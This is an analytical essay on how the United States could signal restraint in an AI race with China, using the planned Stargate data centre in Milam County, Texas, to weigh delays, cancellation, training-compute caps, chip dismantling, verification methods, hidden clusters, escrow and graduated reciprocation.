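The Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, is a useful test. In July 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have 2.5 million H100-equivalents and cost $32.5 billion. The whole facility would use about 1.2 GW, roughly 13% of the capacity planned for Stargate's seven American sites, and 857 MW of that would go to the computing equipment.

Builders began clearing the land in September 2025, and by March 2026 they were putting up the first building's steel frame and roof. Epoch AI expects the site to be finished by the end of 2028. Its median for earlier projects was 2 to 2.5 years from clearing land to reaching 1 GW, which would suggest finishing about a year sooner. The project is therefore far enough along that giving it up could count as a signal, but most of the computing power did not yet exist in the summer of 2026.

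Washington could do four things, and their value as signals differs greatly.

| Act | What the country loses | Could the compute go elsewhere? | What outsiders could check | How hard is it to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay Milam by a year | Some compute, for a while | Yes | Whether construction has stopped | Very easy |
| Cancel Milam while other sites expand | Up to 2.5 million H100-equivalents | Yes, unless the chip orders end too | The empty site, but not easily the national total | Moderately hard: rebuilding takes two to three years |
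| Cap the compute used for frontier training nationally | The ability to train larger models | Only abroad or in secret | Training at declared sites, with tools that are still unproven | Easy, unless the hardware enforces the cap |
| Dismantle chips under inspection | Everything the chips could do | Yes, if the owner buys replacements | The number and type of chips destroyed | Hard if new chips are scarce |

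A delay would be almost worthless as a signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If Milam opened a year late with newer chips, the same electricity could support about 4 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.5 million. A racing state might choose such a delay for commercial reasons.

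Cancelling Milam would be more expensive, but $32.5 billion is only about 16 days of the capital investment that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026. OpenAI could also ask for more capacity at the other Stargate sites. The cancellation would be a much better signal if the government kept the chips off the American market and stopped anyone else from using the land and power equipment for AI.

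A cap on training would more directly restrict what a racing state wants. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of them cap the number of calculations in a single training run, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At 40% of their theoretical speed, Milam's chips could perform 10²⁷ calculations in about six days and 10²⁴ in under nine minutes. The lowest cap would therefore make the site almost useless for training large models, while the highest would rule out only runs longer than about six days.

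Under any of these limits, Milam could still run existing models for customers. A restrained state would keep most of the economic benefit, while a racing state would lose the more powerful models it wanted. A cap therefore separates the two types better than an act that hurts both equally. It could also be compatible with broader economic goals, since IFP argues that deliberately pacing the automation of AI research need not slow innovation overall.

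However, a country gives up nothing by adopting a cap higher than any run its developers were planning. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also points out that reasoning models can gain capabilities without a new training run, by using more computing when they answer a question. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would close part of this gap with a separate, lower limit on further training of a finished model.

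Dismantling chips is the hardest of the four acts to reverse. If the United States destroyed the chips at Milam once the site was complete, it would remove an eighth as much AI compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. But this would also destroy the chips' commercial value, which a restrained state wants as much as a racing state does, so much of the extra cost would not help distinguish the two. A government could also cheat by offering chips it was about to replace, so inspectors would have to check the chips' age as well as their number. A less wasteful option is to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

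The most convincing plan would probably combine a binding cap with leaving Milam unbuilt. The cap would give up what a racing state values most, and the rival could see that Milam was unbuilt while the two countries worked out how to check the cap.

### What can outsiders check?

Satellites could easily confirm that Milam was empty. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Milam was planned to be more than 100 times that size. Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents might cover only 2,000 square metres but need a row of cooling towers, which few American buildings of that size have.

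However, satellite images would not easily show what a working data centre was doing. Power records can reveal a large, steady load, but many other businesses have one too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw up to 500 MW. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run day and night. Power records are therefore most useful for checking a site that inspectors already know about. For example, if a supposedly idle data centre drew 800 MW, inspectors would have reason to question its owner.

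Chip records are the best way to tell whether compute has moved. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that owned them. The records often omit the chips' location, though, and Epoch's data-centre catalogue covered only about 15% of the total. If Washington cancelled Milam, a Chinese analyst could probably learn whether SoftBank had received the chips, but might not learn which building they went to.

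To check a cap, inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, based partly on interviews with 18 experts. Three use technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Inspectors could then repeat part of a declared training run to see whether the results matched, and compare the total declared work with the total that the sensors implied. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

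Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. For now, a rival could therefore confirm that a data centre had not been built much more easily than it could confirm that a training cap was being followed.

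Inspectors might also learn secrets, such as how quickly a country can assemble compute, where its bottlenecks are, and how its leading laboratory works. Daley argues that this can set off a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying shares less, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. An empty site has no such secrets, which is another reason to begin with one.

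### Ruling out a secret project

Even perfect inspection of declared data centres cannot show that a country has no undeclared ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, treats this as a significant challenge. It relies on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to visit a suspicious site.

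How much a hidden data centre matters depends on its size. The table shows roughly what outsiders could see at each size and how long the chips would take to reach two of the proposed limits on training, again assuming they run at 40% of their theoretical speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the computers | What outsiders might notice | Time for 10²⁷ calculations | Time for 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
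| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A large industrial site; difficult to conceal | 5 months | 1.5 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Unusual cooling towers, unless the owner hides them | 4 years | 15 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 40 years | 5 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 400 years | 4 years |

To exceed a compute limit of 10²⁷ operations, a secret project would need a site large enough that intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding it. But a project could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ in five months at a site that looks like a hospital from the air. The compute a project needs will also fall as developers find more efficient methods, so hidden projects will become harder to rule out.

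A state that tries hard to hide a data centre is more likely to succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot fully rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state could put one underground, and Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce enough electricity to run 100,000 H100s without a grid connection. Researchers could not trace the owners of perhaps a million of the world's chips, which puts a very rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

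Controls on new chips would help, because a state could then hide only the chips it already had. Few companies can make the most advanced chips and their components. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An agreement could track chips from these factories to data centres. But China is building its own chip industry, so American officials would need access to Chinese factories as well.

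If a country forgoes a site as large as Milam, openly moving the compute to other sites is a bigger problem than hiding it. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would replace only 4% of the lost compute, while the other Stargate sites could replace all of it. For a training cap, secrecy is the bigger problem, because one hidden cluster could be enough to violate the cap.

No government can have complete proof, so political leaders have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgments rather than scientific ones. He thinks the realistic aim for AI is to catch serious cheating early enough to respond. Finding a forbidden model after its owner has trained and copied it would be too late.

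### How could a state lower the risk of moving first?

A restrained state might meet all these requirements and still be afraid to act alone. Patell and Guest suggest two devices that could help, though they designed both for restraint in use.

The first is escrow, in which a state hands something valuable to a third party and loses it if it breaks its promise. Money works badly, because a racing state could wait until it got the money back and then break its word. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips in another country indefinitely while their owner uses them remotely. If the owner broke the agreement, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

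In the Milam case, the United States could put the 2.5 million H100-equivalents in a country that both sides trusted and use them only to run existing models. The United States would keep much of their value, and China would not have to rely only on an American promise. But the host would need a way to tell whether the Americans were secretly training a model. The plan would also conflict with Trump's promise to stop companies from building data centres abroad.

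Deciding how much to put in escrow is also hard, since AI could make even $32.5 billion look small. Patell and Guest suggest that the amount could grow with the economy, or that states could hand over things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. A very powerful state might take its property back by force, though the host could try to destroy it first.

Their other device is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the forbidden action difficult or impossible instead of punishing it afterwards. A country limiting its buildout could fit chips with hardware that prevents them from working together on very large training runs. Washington could then finish Milam as a site that could serve customers but not train a frontier model.

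*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes related devices that could verify how much compute and data a training run used and how large the model was. The technology may be several years away, and it would not control chips that lack it. It also needs safeguards against abuse, since whoever controls the devices might be able to shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

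A state could also start small. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, in which one side announces a friendly step, carries it out and invites the other to respond. The early steps should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country's security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. If the rival responds well, later steps can carry more risk.

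President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's work and tried something similar in June 1963. In a speech, he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country tested there. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming an American radio broadcast of it, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev matched the initiative, according to The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance an Important Agenda* (2014). Later that year the two countries signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests.

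Kennedy's step was a weak signal by the standards above. The United States could quickly resume atmospheric tests, and it could keep testing underground, which the treaty also allowed. But Kennedy needed only to start an exchange in which neither side risked much, not to prove that his country was restrained. Both leaders had good reason to want such an exchange after the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn.

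Washington could start by letting foreign inspectors visit one data centre. It could then halt work at Milam for six months and ask China to pause a project of its own. If China did, both governments could cancel the projects and their chip orders, and later agree on a cap on AI training. A racing state could copy the first steps without giving up much, but the later ones would require increasingly large sacrifices, and it would eventually have to refuse or cheat.

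Quek's experiments suggest that small gestures may have no effect, so this exchange might never start. It could also be too slow, since a racing state could spend two years exchanging inspections and short pauses while it trained several new generations of models. The steps would therefore need deadlines, and the training cap could not come last.

### Would the rival exploit the step?

If the United States paused only Milam, there would be little risk of China using the pause to catch up. Without Milam, the other Stargate sites would still have roughly 15 to 16 million H100-equivalents, compared with nearly 10 million in China's target for 2030. Milam's planned compute is slightly more than China's entire official AI computing capacity in June 2026, by the rough conversion used earlier. China would need years to build a similar site, and the United States would see the construction by satellite.

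But the same lead makes the sacrifice a weaker signal. Even if the United States were racing, it might give up Milam to persuade China to slow down, because the United States would still be far ahead. China could not match the sacrifice in absolute terms, because it is larger than China's whole official capacity. It might be fairer to ask China for the same share of its capacity, 13%, or about 290,000 H100-equivalents. Washington might accept that for one site, but a permanent agreement would have to settle which country stayed ahead.

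*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Washington would probably reject the plan because it would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. But if the agreement preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspection would not resolve this dispute.

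### Would the rival see weakness, or only a company's decision?

China might also conclude that the United States had given in to pressure, as Bob Dole thought the Soviet Union would when Carter cancelled the B-1. It might then make further demands instead of responding in kind. The United States could reduce this risk by choosing a site with reliable funding and local support, and by continuing to build elsewhere until China responded. Setting a date for restarting work would also show that the offer had limits. But each precaution makes the sacrifice smaller or easier to reverse, so a government cannot fully protect itself from looking weak without weakening the signal.

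Chinese analysts might credit a decision to forgo Milam to a company rather than to the US government. SoftBank is due to own the site's chips, and SB Energy has reportedly been discussing very expensive loans. If work there simply stopped, most observers would blame the lenders.

Washington could make its responsibility clear by compensating the companies. Congress would probably have to approve the payment, after a public debate and in a recorded vote. The full $32.5 billion would be more than six times what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission. The government would also have to prohibit other companies from replacing the lost compute, or the payment would only move the project elsewhere.

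China would have the opposite problem. Outsiders would readily attribute the decision to its government, but they might doubt that the project ever existed. The government would have to show them the site, the chips and the power supply before giving up the project, which would reveal some of what it usually keeps secret.
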